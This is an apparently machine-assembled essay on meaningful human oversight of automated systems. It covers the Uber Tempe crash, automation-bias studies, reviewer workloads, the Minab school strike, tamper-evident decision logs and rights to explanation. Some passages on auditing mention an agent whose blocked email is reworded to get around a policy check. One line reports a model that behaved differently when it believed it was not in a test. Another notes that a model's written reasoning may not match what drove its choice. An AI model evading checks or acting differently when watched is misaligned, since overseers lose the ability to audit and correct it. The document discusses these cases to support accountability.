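These properties don't settle whose reasons should count. A passenger's interest in safety may favour suspending a driver quickly, while the driver's interest in earning a living favours waiting, and a system can't do both. Tracing also seems too easy to satisfy if it only takes one engineer who understands the system, even if that engineer is asleep when it fails. Liu and Xu report that meaningful human control still has no universally accepted definition, and that the United States has criticised it as subjective and ambiguous.

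### Responsibility without control

The third property implies that nobody should bear more responsibility than their control justifies. An organisation that finds a mismatch can either give the supervisor more control or expect less of them. *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), by the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish, describes what happens when it does neither. Elish compares the human operator of an automated system to the part of a car that crumples in a collision. That part protects the people in the car, whereas the operator protects the technology and its makers by absorbing the blame. One of Elish's cases is the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447, in which the autopilot disconnected and left the pilots to deal with a situation they had rarely practised.

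*Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) similarly argues that courts and legislators should avoid making human supervisors scapegoats, because many oversight failures come from technical design choices those supervisors can't influence. But some supervisors do have the power to prevent harm and fail to use it. A fatal crash in Arizona involved both kinds of failure.

### The crash in Tempe

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, a Volvo that Uber was using to test self-driving software hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, away from any crosswalk. An operator, Rafaela Vasquez, sat in the driver's seat, and her job was to watch the road and take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last seconds before the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*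 (2019).

| Seconds before impact | The car | The operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Drives itself at about 44 mph | Looks down towards her phone, which is streaming a television show |
| 5.6 | Detects Herzberg and classifies her as a vehicle | Still looking down |
| 5.2 to 1.5 | Reclassifies her repeatedly as "other", a vehicle or a bicycle, discarding her past movements each time | Still looking down |
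| 1.2 | Recognises an emergency and holds off braking for one second, without an alert | Still looking down |
| 1 | Still holding off | Looks up |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans to slow down gently | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Travels at 39 mph | Starts to steer |

Vasquez braked 0.7 seconds after the impact. The NTSB calculated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start to respond in time to prevent the crash. Vasquez had a clear view, a working brake and the authority to use it, but she had looked down for 34% of the time the car was moving, once for 26.5 seconds.

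Uber's decisions made the car much more dependent on her. The company had programmed the one-second delay because it worried that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. If the car could no longer avoid a collision within its braking limit, the software would not brake hard just to reduce the impact. Uber had also switched off Volvo's emergency braking during tests to avoid radar interference. Volvo's simulations suggest that this system might have prevented the crash or made it less severe. About five months earlier, Uber had cut the operators in each car from two to one. The company filmed its operators, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings.

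The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It also listed contributing factors: Uber's poor risk assessment, its weak oversight of operators, its failure to deal with their complacency, Herzberg's crossing and Arizona's lax supervision of testing. Prosecutors decided in 2019 not to charge Uber. They charged Vasquez with negligent homicide, and she pleaded guilty to endangerment. Newsday's *The backup driver in the 1st death by a fully autonomous car* (2023) reports that a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. ABC15's *Backup driver in self-driving Uber that killed woman pleads guilty* reports that the plea agreement would reduce the offence to a misdemeanour if she completed her probation.

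Vasquez was partly to blame, so this isn't a pure case of a moral crumple zone. But she, the person nearest the failure, was the only one convicted of a crime, even though Uber had designed a job that people do badly and had hardly checked whether she was doing it. Uber later put a second operator back in each car, installed cameras that warn operators who look away for several seconds, and allowed the software to brake in an emergency even when braking could only soften the impact.

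### Why reliable systems are hard to supervise

Vasquez's inattention followed a known pattern. The NTSB cites research showing that people are worse at noticing failures in systems that rarely fail. In *Algorithmic Decision-Making and the Control Problem* (2019), John Zerilli and colleagues build on this finding. They argue that people keep checking a tool that is often wrong but relax as it improves, so they are likely to miss the few errors that remain. They conclude that, with some exceptions, organisations should use such tools for high-stakes decisions only if the tools are significantly better than people at the task. Such a tool makes so few errors that the supervisor's complacency matters much less. They also recommend dividing the work so that people keep the parts they do better, instead of monitoring software all day.

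Some invented numbers show how better software can produce worse results.

| Share of the software's decisions that are wrong | Share of those errors the reviewer misses | Errors that get through per 1,000 decisions |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 20% | 20 |
| 3% | 80% | 24 |
| 0.1% | 100% | 1 |

In the second row, the software makes fewer than a third as many errors as in the first, but more errors get past the reviewer. In the last row, the reviewer catches no errors, but this makes little difference. How much real reviewers relax has to be measured, and it varies with the task.

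### What experiments show about human review

Human reviewers can fail by following bad advice (*automation bias*) or by rejecting good advice (*algorithm aversion*). Some of the largest measured effects of automation bias come from medicine. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms that inexperienced radiologists rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. Expertise reduced the drop but did not prevent it, as the share for very experienced radiologists fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. A real tool might be wrong less often, which by Zerilli's argument could make its errors even harder to catch.

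People catch errors much more easily when the evidence is on the screen. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people to check greenhouse gas figures against tables from company reports. They told participants that the figures came from an AI, but had planted the errors themselves. Participants caught 82% of typing errors and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category, but just 31% of errors that they could recognise only by applying the rules for what counts as a valid figure. A mistaken fraud flag probably resembles this last group, since the route really was long and nothing in the file looks wrong.

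Offering the best performers a small bonus made no difference. People who liked AI missed more errors than sceptics did. When participants had to supply a correction for each figure they rejected, they rejected fewer figures, both wrong and right, and their overall accuracy barely changed. A platform should therefore make overruling the AI no more work than confirming its output, though this may also lead to more mistaken overrides.

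*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US military academy, with 702 young, university-educated members of the public. Participants had up to ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. They then received advice from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. In the easier rounds with AI advice, the public switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 9.0% of trials and the cadets in 3.9%. These figures include trials where the advice was right. When it was wrong, the estimated rates were about 18% for the public and 8% for the cadets, after adjusting for differences such as age and knowledge of AI.

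Kahn and colleagues think military training may explain the difference, but they didn't test this, and they surveyed the public three years before the cadets. Everyone had to give an answer before seeing the advice, which may have kept the error rates low. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites evidence that this procedure reduces over-reliance. It would be easy to copy. For example, reviewers could look at a driver's route before seeing the fraud score.

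Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials. This figure probably overstates distrust. The number of trials they counted is close to the total number of easy rounds with AI advice, so the 45% seems to include people who had already answered correctly and had no reason to switch. Algorithm aversion is still a real danger. In 1988, the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner after its crew rejected the combat system's correct identification of the aircraft as civilian. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites a study of Kentucky judges who at first adjusted their decisions to a risk tool's recommendations, then gradually returned to their previous habits.

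Explanations help less than one might expect. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases each, either with no AI or with one of three kinds of advice from GPT-4, which was an old model by then.

| Advice | Change in accuracy compared with no AI | How often radiologists followed a wrong diagnosis with a faulty explanation |
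|---|---|---|
| A diagnosis with little or no explanation | +5.0 points (could be chance) | 30.6% |
| A ranked list of five diagnoses | +2.5 points (could be chance) | 80.0% |
| A diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | +12.2 points | 30.4% |

Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps doctors find and correct the AI's errors. The last column doesn't support this, because radiologists followed wrong diagnoses about as often with the reasoning as with little or no explanation. The AI was also right more often when it reasoned step by step (80% of cases instead of 75%), so better advice may explain some of the improvement. The clearest finding is that a ranked list made wrong diagnoses much more persuasive. *Trusting the Tool* describes a plausible general rule that explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the AI's answer is easier than working it out alone. A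 map with the closed road marked on it would meet this condition, unlike a paragraph about why the route is suspicious.

### Green's case against oversight rules

Results like these led Ben Green to question whether laws should rely on human oversight at all. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Green examined 41 such policies and argued that people can't reliably do what the policies ask of them, and that the promise of oversight makes it easier for governments to adopt flawed software and then blame the person in charge of it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* reports that in an earlier experiment by Green and Yiling Chen, showing people a risk score in pretrial cases widened the racial disparity in their decisions under some conditions.

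Green would make institutions responsible instead. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to justify its use, show evidence that the proposed oversight works, and let the public review and approve the plan.

One reply is that Green judges human reviewers mainly by how well they correct errors. Crootof and colleagues' list of roles suggests that a person may be worth including for other reasons, such as letting a driver speak to someone who can listen. But a company that keeps reviewers to respect people's dignity shouldn't claim that they make its decisions accurate.

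Another reply is that oversight can be improved. The cadets resisted bad advice better than the public, very experienced radiologists did better than beginners, and how the advice was presented made a large difference. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds that the strength of automation bias seems to depend on the task, the interface and whether people are accountable for the result. These findings weaken the claim that people can't supervise algorithms, but they support Green's demand for evidence, since nobody can tell in advance which arrangement will work. A platform could collect some of that evidence by adding a few cases with known errors to its reviewers' queue and counting how many the reviewers catch, without acting on those cases.

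### How many cases a person can review

Even an excellent reviewer needs time. A person who had to review 1,000 decisions in an eight-hour shift would have about 29 seconds for each. Beck's participants spent about 55 seconds on each table and still missed more than two-thirds of the errors that required applying the rules.

Suppose a platform flags 1,000 drivers a day for fraud and a proper review takes ten minutes. Reviewing them all takes about 167 hours. If each reviewer can concentrate on cases for six hours a day, the platform needs 28 reviewers at work every day.

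It also needs some slack. If flags arrive around the clock, reviews will keep an average of 10,000 ÷ 1,440 = 6.94 people busy at any moment, so seven reviewers might seem enough. But flags don't arrive evenly, and some cases take longer than others. A standard queueing formula, which assumes random arrivals and highly variable review times, gives these averages:

| Reviewers on duty | Share of their time spent on cases | Average wait before a review starts |
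|---|---|---|
| 7 | 99% | About 3 hours |
| 8 | 87% | 6 minutes |
| 9 | 77% | 2 minutes |

Adding one reviewer cuts the wait from hours to minutes. If a manager then removed one because reviewers were idle for an eighth of their shift, the long waits would return and widen the execution gap.

A platform that can't afford this has to reduce the number of cases that need a full review. If it withheld only the disputed fare in 800 of the 1,000 cases, it would need six reviewers a day instead of 28 to handle the remaining 200. It could also review a random sample, though this mainly reveals patterns. If 1% of suspensions are wrong, a sample of 50 has about a 40% chance of including at least one wrong suspension, and a sample of 300 has about a 95% chance. By the time of the review, every driver in the sample has lost their account, including those the auditor clears.

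### The Minab school strike

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (November 2026) reported that Maven, an American military system that uses AI to help identify targets, helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. That averages about one every 86 seconds, but people could have had longer to approve each strike, because many people can review targets at the same time and the military may have prepared some targets long before the war.

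The number of reviewers therefore matters as much as the pace. Kahn and colleagues write that an American unit with 20 people using Maven had performed about as well as a targeting cell in the Iraq war that needed more than 2,000. If 20 people worked in two 12-hour shifts of ten to review 1,000 targets in a day, they would have about 14 minutes of staff time for each target. With 2,000 people in two equal shifts, there would be 24 hours of staff time for each. The military has not said how many people reviewed the targets in Iran or how long they took, so these figures only illustrate how much a smaller staff could reduce checking.

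On the first day of the war, two American missiles hit a primary school in the southern Iranian town of Minab. According to *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (EconoTimes, 2026), a United Nations mission counted 157 deaths and found grounds to believe the strike was a war crime. The article also relays a Bloomberg report that Maven had recommended the school site as a target. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), from a partisan newsletter, reports that Bloomberg's sources were officials involved in an internal Pentagon review, and that they blamed flawed intelligence, outdated satellite images, staff cuts and too much reliance on AI.

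Palantir, which makes Maven, says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (September 2026). Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's model Claude at the time. According to The Next Web, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision, but he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played in the strike. David Petraeus, a retired American general, believes that a human made the final decision.

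That may well be true, but it doesn't show that the person had meaningful control. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, argues in the institute's *Phase two of military AI has arrived* that nobody could check a conclusion an AI drew from thousands of pieces of data. A reviewer might not have needed to check them all. If the account of outdated images is right, the most useful facts would have been the date of the latest image and whether anyone had recently confirmed what the building was used for. Both could be required before a strike. Without them, a reviewer could study an old image for 14 minutes or 24 hours and still miss the school.

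The military opened an inquiry in March. In July, The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* cited a CNN report that the military had delayed a related review of the intelligence. Newsweek reported that the Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November. Until it does, outsiders can't establish what Maven recommended, who approved the strike or what that person could see.

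## Keeping records that allow a decision to be reconstructed

Even the Pentagon can answer those questions about Minab only if its systems and staff recorded enough at the time. A *decision record* is the stored evidence of what information a system had, which rule it applied, who approved the action and what followed. The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically. This duty applies from 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses the Act lists and from 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products (Zhao, 2026, *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*). The Act doesn't specify which records would settle a particular dispute.

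### What a record has to contain

A safety manager who asks about a conveyor restart will want to know what information the planner had, which rule and model version applied, who approved the restart, what the machine did and what happened next. The record below is invented.

| Question | Field | Sample entry | What nobody can establish without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| What was known? | State of the line | Idle, not paused; version 41, read at 10:14:02.1 | Whether the planner had received news of a pause |
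| | Sensor reading and its age | Camera 2: cell empty; image 80 ms old | Whether the check of the cell relied on an old image |
| Which rule and model? | Rule version | Restart rule 7: not paused, cell empty, right product | Whether the restart met the rule in force that day |
| | Model version and settings | Planner 3.2, instructions 18, random seed 5521 | Whether the same model would make the same choice again |
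| Who approved? | Approval | Operator 12, 10:14:05.0, conveyor 3, this restart only | Whether the approval covered this restart |
| | What the approver saw | Parts waiting; live view of the cell | Whether the operator could have noticed a person |
| What was done? | Command and final check | Restart conveyor 3; expected version 41, found 41; belt started at 10:14:05.2 | Whether the belt started before or after a pause |
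| | Reference number | R-2071, in every system's log | Which request led to which movement of the belt |
| What followed? | Outcome | Belt ran for six minutes; no stop, no injury | Whether the restart did any harm |

Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026) prove in *Auditable Agents* that if a rule depends on a field the log never includes, nobody can determine from the log whether the system obeyed the rule, however many events it contains. For example, if every restart needs approval and the log has no approval field, an auditor can't tell from the log whether the planner complied. They call such cases undecidable.

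A log can also contain every completed action but leave out how the actions are connected. In an example from the same paper, an agent reads customer records and tries to send an email, which a policy check blocks. A person then approves a reworded version, and the agent sends it. If the log omits the blocked attempt, an auditor can't tell a routine email from an attempt to get around the check. The factory should therefore record refused restarts too, because a planner that succeeds on its tenth request deserves more scrutiny than one that succeeds on its first.

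### Making records hard to alter

Kroll and colleagues (2017) point out in *Accountable Algorithms* that logs are ordinary files, so someone can rewrite them to describe events that never happened. Organisations often send important logs to a separate machine with restricted access. They can also link the entries with a *hash*, a short fingerprint that a program calculates from data. Changing a single character produces a different hash, and there is no practical way to find other data with the same hash.

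*aiAuthZ* (2026), which describes a system for checking agents' permissions, calculates the hash of each entry from the previous hash, the entry's number and its contents:

*h*ᵢ = H(*h*ᵢ₋₁, *i*, contents of entry *i*)

Suppose a restart injures an operator and the log has three entries. The hashes here are invented and much shorter than real ones.

| Entry | Contents | Previous hash | Hash | Hash if someone rewrites the chain |
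|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14:02:10, operator pauses conveyor 3 | 0000 | 7c1e | e95d |
| 2 | 14:02:12, planner requests restart of conveyor 3 | 7c1e | b308 | 20b6 |
| 3 | 14:02:13, controller starts conveyor 3 | b308 | 4fa2 | d713 |

A manager who wants to hide the pause changes "conveyor 3" to "conveyor 8" in the first entry. An auditor's program recalculates that entry's hash and gets e95d, but the second entry still contains 7c1e, so the program reports a break. If the manager recalculated all three hashes, the chain would be consistent again. The auditor would then notice the change only by comparing the last hash, now d713, with the original, 4fa2, in a copy the manager couldn't change. The factory might have left that copy with its insurer or a labour inspector.

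The more often the factory deposits a copy, the fewer recent records someone could alter unnoticed. *AuthGuard-R* (2026), a proposed defence for robots controlled by language models, suggests depositing one after every privileged action in high-risk settings, but only at the end of each mission in a low-risk simulator. Digital signatures add protection by letting outsiders verify who produced an entry.

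### Finding entries that nobody wrote

A hash chain protects the entries it contains, but it can't reveal an event that no one recorded. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) explicitly excludes completeness from the goals of its recording system. Deletions from the end of a log can also go undetected. The checking program in *PerceptFence* (2026), a privacy tool for AI assistants that view a user's screen, accepts a shortened log and even an empty one.

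To find missing entries, an auditor needs a second record that the system under examination doesn't write. The conveyor's controller could keep its own count of belt starts. If it counted 212 in a week and the planner's log and the operators' log together listed 209, three starts would need explaining. The auditor should also look for logged restarts with no matching belt movement, which suggest a false entry or a lost command.

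Zhao applies this method to a constructed example in which a company claims that a person approves every external email its agent sends. The agent, the server that grants permissions and the mail gateway each keep a log.

| Email | Agent's log | Permission server's log | Gateway's log | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | Names a permission | A person approved it beforehand for this recipient and attachment | Delivered, same attachment | Met the policy |
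| Second | A user clicked "confirm" in the chat window | No permission, and the log is complete | Delivered | Broke the policy |
| Third | Names no permission | Lost when the company moved its data | – | Undecidable |

The second email is enough to disprove the company's claim, but an auditor would need evidence covering every email in the period to support it. An auditor with only the agent's log would have seen a confirmation and might have accepted it as an approval. The factory also has to choose whose log to trust. If the planner writes its own record of who approved a restart, a faulty planner can record an approval that nobody gave.

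### Proving that one rule applied to everyone

Platforms often keep their fraud rules secret because cheating drivers would adapt to them. A suspended driver may then suspect that the platform invented a rule just for their case. Kroll and colleagues call the assurance this driver lacks *procedural regularity*. It requires that the operator use the same rule for each decision, fix the rule before knowing whom it will affect, and be able to reproduce each decision from the rule and the data. If the decision involves chance, no interested party may control the random numbers.

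Publishing the software wouldn't prove all this, because the published version might not be the one that ran. Kroll and colleagues instead use *cryptographic commitments*, which work like sealed envelopes. A program combines a document with a long random key to produce a short code that the platform can publish. Nobody can work out the document from the code, and the platform can't later produce a different document that fits it. The platform later reveals the key along with the document. With a plain hash, which has no key, anyone could uncover a document containing only a minimum rating by hashing every possible rating until one matched.

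For a suspension, the method would work as follows:

1. On 1 March, the platform publishes commitment *A* to its fraud rule.
2. On 9 March, it suspends a driver and publishes commitment *B* to the trip data and commitment *C* to the outcome.
3. It also publishes a *zero-knowledge proof*, which anyone can check by computer, that applying the rule in *A* to the data in *B* gives the outcome in *C*. The proof reveals neither the rule nor the data.
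4. If the driver sues, a court can order the platform to open the commitments and confirm that the contents match.

If the proofs for all suspensions refer to the same *A*, the platform used one rule for everyone. If a platform's model updated itself after each case, the platform would have to publish a new commitment every time, and drivers would no longer be judged by the same rule.

The main example in *Accountable Algorithms* is the American lottery for 50,000 immigrant visas a year. Some applicants suspect that the government favours certain people, and programming errors led it to announce incorrect results in the 2012 lottery. The software drew fresh random numbers each time it ran, so nobody could repeat a draw to check it. Kroll and colleagues would have the State Department commit to the software in advance and generate all the random numbers from one recorded starting value, or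 *seed*. Part of the seed would come from a public ceremony, so that officials couldn't try seeds until their favourites won. Proving that nobody had added fake applicants would be harder.

Other researchers have applied these tools to government secrecy. In the system described in *Practical Accountability of Secret Processes*, judges, police and companies publish commitments to surveillance orders and prove that their actions are consistent with one another. *Public Accountability vs. Secret Laws* extends the idea to cases where the rules themselves are secret, with a design that prevents officials from backdating records.

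None of this shows that the rule is a good one. A platform could prove that it suspends every driver whose trip is 20% longer than the shortest route, including those who drove around a closed road. The proof would be valid even if the trip data were wrong, since it covers only what the platform did with the data. A rule fixed in advance can also target individuals, since Kroll and colleagues note that a postcode, gender and birth month may be enough to single someone out. A zero-knowledge proof can test some properties of a secret rule, such as whether changing the applicant's gender would change a credit score, but people first have to decide which properties matter.

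### Recorders in vehicles, robots and software agents

Many cars have an event data recorder, which saves data such as speed and braking for a few seconds around a crash. The data can show how a car moved, but not why its software moved it that way. Uber's test car in Tempe recorded much more, so the NTSB could also trace how its software classified Elaine Herzberg from moment to moment.

*AuthGuard-R* proposes a similar record of a robot's decisions. The robot's software adds an entry to a hash chain whenever it accepts an action, rejects it or refers it for approval. The entry includes a digest of the evidence, such as the version of the mission, the reason for the decision and the result of the safety check. The operator also has to keep the evidence itself, because a digest can confirm that a file is genuine but can't recreate it.

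Several proposals from 2026 would do the same for software agents. Cheng and colleagues suggest *decision journals* that contain the agent's circumstances, sources, reasoning and actions, the policy conditions that applied, and any human corrections. *SAFESHIELD* (Zhou, Sentis and Choudhary, 2026) describes a system with built-in *decision traces* that screens the questions sent to a small language model and the model's answers. Each trace identifies the stage that made the decision, the policy, the evidence and the outcome. The system records the requests it allows as well as those it blocks, because allowing a request is also a decision. In one sample entry it allowed a question about the capital of France, and in another it blocked a request for bomb-making instructions and named the rule responsible.

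Recording a refusal doesn't stop the action. When Zhou and colleagues let their system record its rejections without enforcing them, the share of harmful requests it intercepted fell from 81.5% to 54.0%.

Wang goes furthest by attaching evidence to each action. The system checks whether an action is allowed, opens a certificate for it, records the assumptions behind it, waits for any necessary approval and then adds the outcome. The certificate names who requested the action, who owns the policy and who had final authority. Blocked actions get certificates too. An auditor can later have the software recalculate the decision and flag any difference from the stored version.

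Wang also measured how complete the evidence was. If the system should receive a receipt from each of four stages of an action and gets two, completeness is 2 ÷ 4 = 0.5. Completeness was 0.516 across 96 test sequences, partly because some agent platforms reported only after acting. This is a useful warning to companies that run agents on other firms' platforms, but Wang works for the company that makes the system and hasn't released the test cases.

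### What recording costs

Keeping these records takes little time. In *AuditWeave* (2026), adding entries to a hash chain took 93 times as long as adding them to an ordinary list, but one processor core could still add about 44,600 a second, or one every 0.02 ms. Wang's system took 0.35 ms per action on average. Nian and colleagues describe a system that checks each action against a policy before it happens and keeps a signed, hash-chained record. It added a median of 8.3 ms per action, and no more than 23.1 ms for 99% of actions.

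These delays hardly matter to a planner that takes a second to decide. But 8.3 ms would use most of the conveyor controller's 10 ms cycle, so the controller should save a few essential fields and leave other software to sign and store them.

Reconstructing events is much less reliable without a log. Nian and colleagues discuss a method that hides statistical signals in the text agents write, so that an auditor can later work out which agent wrote which part. In the main tests, with four to six agents working together, the method attributed 82–87% of the text correctly. When the researchers removed every label identifying an agent, the rate was 22–24%.

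### When the recorded reason is not the real one

A log may accurately record incomplete information. If the platform's software has no field for road closures, its record of a suspension will have none either, and an auditor who reruns the decision will get the same wrong answer. The sample record has a similar weakness, because "cell empty" is the camera's output and may be wrong. Keeping the image would let someone check whether the cell was empty.

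A decision journal that includes a model's reasoning records what the model wrote, but something else may have driven its choice. In Anthropic's replays of the Mythos 5 incident, extra signs that the internet was real changed what the model wrote far more than what it did.

Engineers can test a stated reason by rerunning the decision with one fact changed. Suppose the planner wrote that it requested a restart because the cell was empty. If it makes the same request when the engineers change the input to "person in the cell", the stated reason can't be the whole explanation. They should repeat the test several times, since a language model's output is often partly random. They also need the original inputs and the exact model version, which the supplier may have withdrawn.

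### Privacy and retention

The fields that make a decision easy to reconstruct are often the most intrusive. A driver's routes can reveal where passengers live, and camera images of the cell also show how operators work. One response is to record less. *PerceptFence* logs its decisions about what an assistant may see, but not the text on the screen. This protects the user's privacy, but an auditor can't check from the log whether the software classified the text correctly.

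Another response is to delete the sensitive parts later. *aiAuthZ* encrypts them and erases them after a set period, but keeps the hashes and outcomes, so the chain can still be verified. Years later, the platform could still prove that it had suspended a driver on a particular day, but not that the driver's route justified the suspension. The AI Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs may be too short for a driver who challenges a suspension after eight months. A platform could reasonably delete most trip data on schedule and keep the full record of any case that is still open to challenge. Until it deletes the data, it should encrypt them and let only investigators read them.

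### Seeing a system and holding it to account

A company can keep good records and still be unaccountable. Ananny and Crawford argue in *Seeing without knowing* that people too easily assume if they can see inside a system, they can understand and govern it. Exposing a problem changes little if the company can ignore the criticism, and a company can also hide an important entry among millions of trivial ones. Ananny and Crawford would look at how the software, staff and surrounding institutions work together, since no single part explains the result. For Uber, that would mean examining how managers set reviewers' targets as well as how the model scores a route.

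Somebody also has to read the records. *Transparent to whom* concludes that algorithms can't be held accountable "without a critical audience". That audience can be auditors rather than the general public. *Towards Accountability in the Use of Artificial Intelligence for Public Administrations* (2021) distinguishes direct accountability, in which an agency shows the public how it decides, from indirect accountability, in which auditors examine the agency on the public's behalf. Auditors can see trip data and fraud rules that a platform couldn't safely publish, though what a suspended driver is entitled to see is a separate question. But the paper reviewed 16 sets of guidelines on AI in government and found that they needed to be clearer about what auditors can demand and what their audits are for. An auditor who may inspect only the records a company chooses to hand over can't compare the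 planner's log with the controller's count.

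## Giving reasons and hearing appeals

Unlike an auditor, who may examine thousands of decisions, a suspended driver needs to overturn only one. To do that, the driver has to know which facts the platform used, which rule it applied, why the rule led to this result, and who can change it. The messages below are invented.

| What the driver needs | A useless message | A useful message |
|---|---|---|
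| The facts used | We noticed unusual activity | Your trip on 4 March covered 14 km, and the shortest route was 9 km |
| The rule applied | You broke our guidelines | We suspend drivers after three trips in a month that are over 40% longer than the shortest route |
| Why it led to this result | Our system made this decision | This was your third such trip, after those on 1 and 2 March |
| Someone who can change it | Do not reply to this message | Send any evidence to this address; a reviewer who can restore your account will answer within a day |

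The useful message gives the driver something to check. If the road was closed on 4 March, the driver can send proof. The reviewer must then be free to consider it, even if the software has no field for road closures.

An *explanation of the model* describes how the software got from its data to its output. A *justification of the decision* shows that there was good reason to act. The useful message fully explains the suspension, but the suspension is still unjustified if the driver was avoiding a closed road. A decision can be justified even when nobody can explain the model, for instance if a reviewer confirms the fraud from other evidence.

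To justify a decision, a platform has to give reasons that support it, but it doesn't have to trace every calculation in its model. *When is automated decision making legitimate?* quotes the legal scholar Katherine Strandburg, who points out that institutions that require officials to give reasons don't expect an accurate report of what went on in the official's head.

Huang and Grote (2026) report in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* that some critics think a right to explanation holds software to a higher standard than other institutions. This objection has some force against demands to reveal the model's inner workings, but much less against the four items in the table, which any competent office could provide.

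### Dun & Bradstreet Austria

An Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer, known as CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found that she wasn't creditworthy enough. Her attempt to find out why led to the Court of Justice of the European Union's judgment in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (27 February 2025) on what companies have to explain.

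The Austrian data protection authority ordered the agency to give CK meaningful information about the logic of the assessment. The agency had told her only that it gave certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". It went to court, arguing that a trade secret protected anything further. It lost in October 2019 but still told her nothing more. Vienna's city council, which was supposed to enforce the ruling, decided that the agency had done enough, so CK went to court again.

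She had received little information, and it appeared to be false. It indicated that she had very good credit, although the assessment behind the refusal had found her unable to afford €10 a month. An expert appointed by the Vienna court thought she needed her data, the mathematical formula, the value the agency had given her for each factor, and the ranges of data that received the same value. The expert also wanted her to have a list of the scores the agency had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers, so that she could check this information.

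The CJEU defined the duty differently, holding that people have a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data, in a form they can understand. They must be able to tell which of their data the company used, however complicated its process is. Sending a formula or describing every step isn't enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. The court suggested that it might be enough to tell CK how far different data would have changed the result. If the agency had shown her one result and used another, it also had to explain the difference.

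The court based this right on the right to contest a decision, since people can't properly challenge one without knowing the reasons for it. The ruling also settled whether the GDPR created a right to an explanation, which academics had argued about for six years, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*.

A company that thinks an explanation would reveal a trade secret or other people's data must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests on each side and decides how much the person may see. Austrian law had generally denied people access whenever it would compromise a trade secret, but the CJEU ruled that EU law doesn't allow such a blanket exclusion.

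A platform that feared disclosure would teach drivers how to cheat could therefore ask a court to let it withhold the exact threshold in its fraud rule. It would probably still have to tell drivers that the length of their routes had counted against them. But this procedure is slow. The CJEU ruled more than five years after an Austrian court first found in CK's favour, and a suspended driver can't wait that long to start earning again.

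### Article 86 of the AI Act

CK's right to an explanation under the GDPR depends on the decision being solely automated. The EU AI Act's *Article 86* also covers decisions that a person makes based on a high-risk AI system's output. If the decision has legal or similarly significant effects that the affected person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights, they can ask the organisation that used the system for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

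Article 86 applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right, so it matters most when a human makes the final decision. For example, a driver could use it if a reviewer suspended their account based on a fraud score from a high-risk system.

Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026, although its practical effect before December 2027 is uncertain. In July 2026, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed many duties for high-risk systems because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. Holistic AI's *Article 113* reproduces the amended timetable, which postpones three sections of the Act's third chapter. Article 86 kept its original date because it is in a different chapter.

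However, the postponed sections include the rules that classify systems as high-risk, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. For uses such as employment and essential services, those rules don't apply until 2 December 2027. A company could argue that no such system is legally high-risk yet, so nobody can use Article 86 against it. A claimant could reply that Article 86 refers directly to the Act's list of high-risk uses, and that lawmakers chose not to postpone the article. Both arguments are plausible, and anyone who relies on Article 86 before that date will probably have to answer the company's argument.

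### A correct explanation of a wrong decision

The CJEU's suggestion about different data describes a *counterfactual explanation*, which states how the result would have changed if some fact had been different. As Huang and Grote point out, these explanations are easy to generate and understand, and a company can produce them without revealing how its model works.

Suppose a lender uses this invented formula and approves anyone who scores at least 45:

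score = 50 + 10 × (monthly income in thousands of euros) − 15 × (missed payments) − 15 × *D*

*D* is 1 if the applicant lives in a district where many people have defaulted, and 0 otherwise. An applicant earns €2,500 a month, has two missed payments on file and lives in such a district. The score is 50 + 25 − 30 − 15 = 30, so the lender refuses the loan. Any one of three changes would have reversed the decision.

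| Change | New score | Most likely use |
|---|---|---|
| One missed payment instead of two | 45 | Checking the file for a mistake |
| An income of €4,000 instead of €2,500 | 45 | Planning a later application |
| An address in another district | 45 | Challenging the rule |

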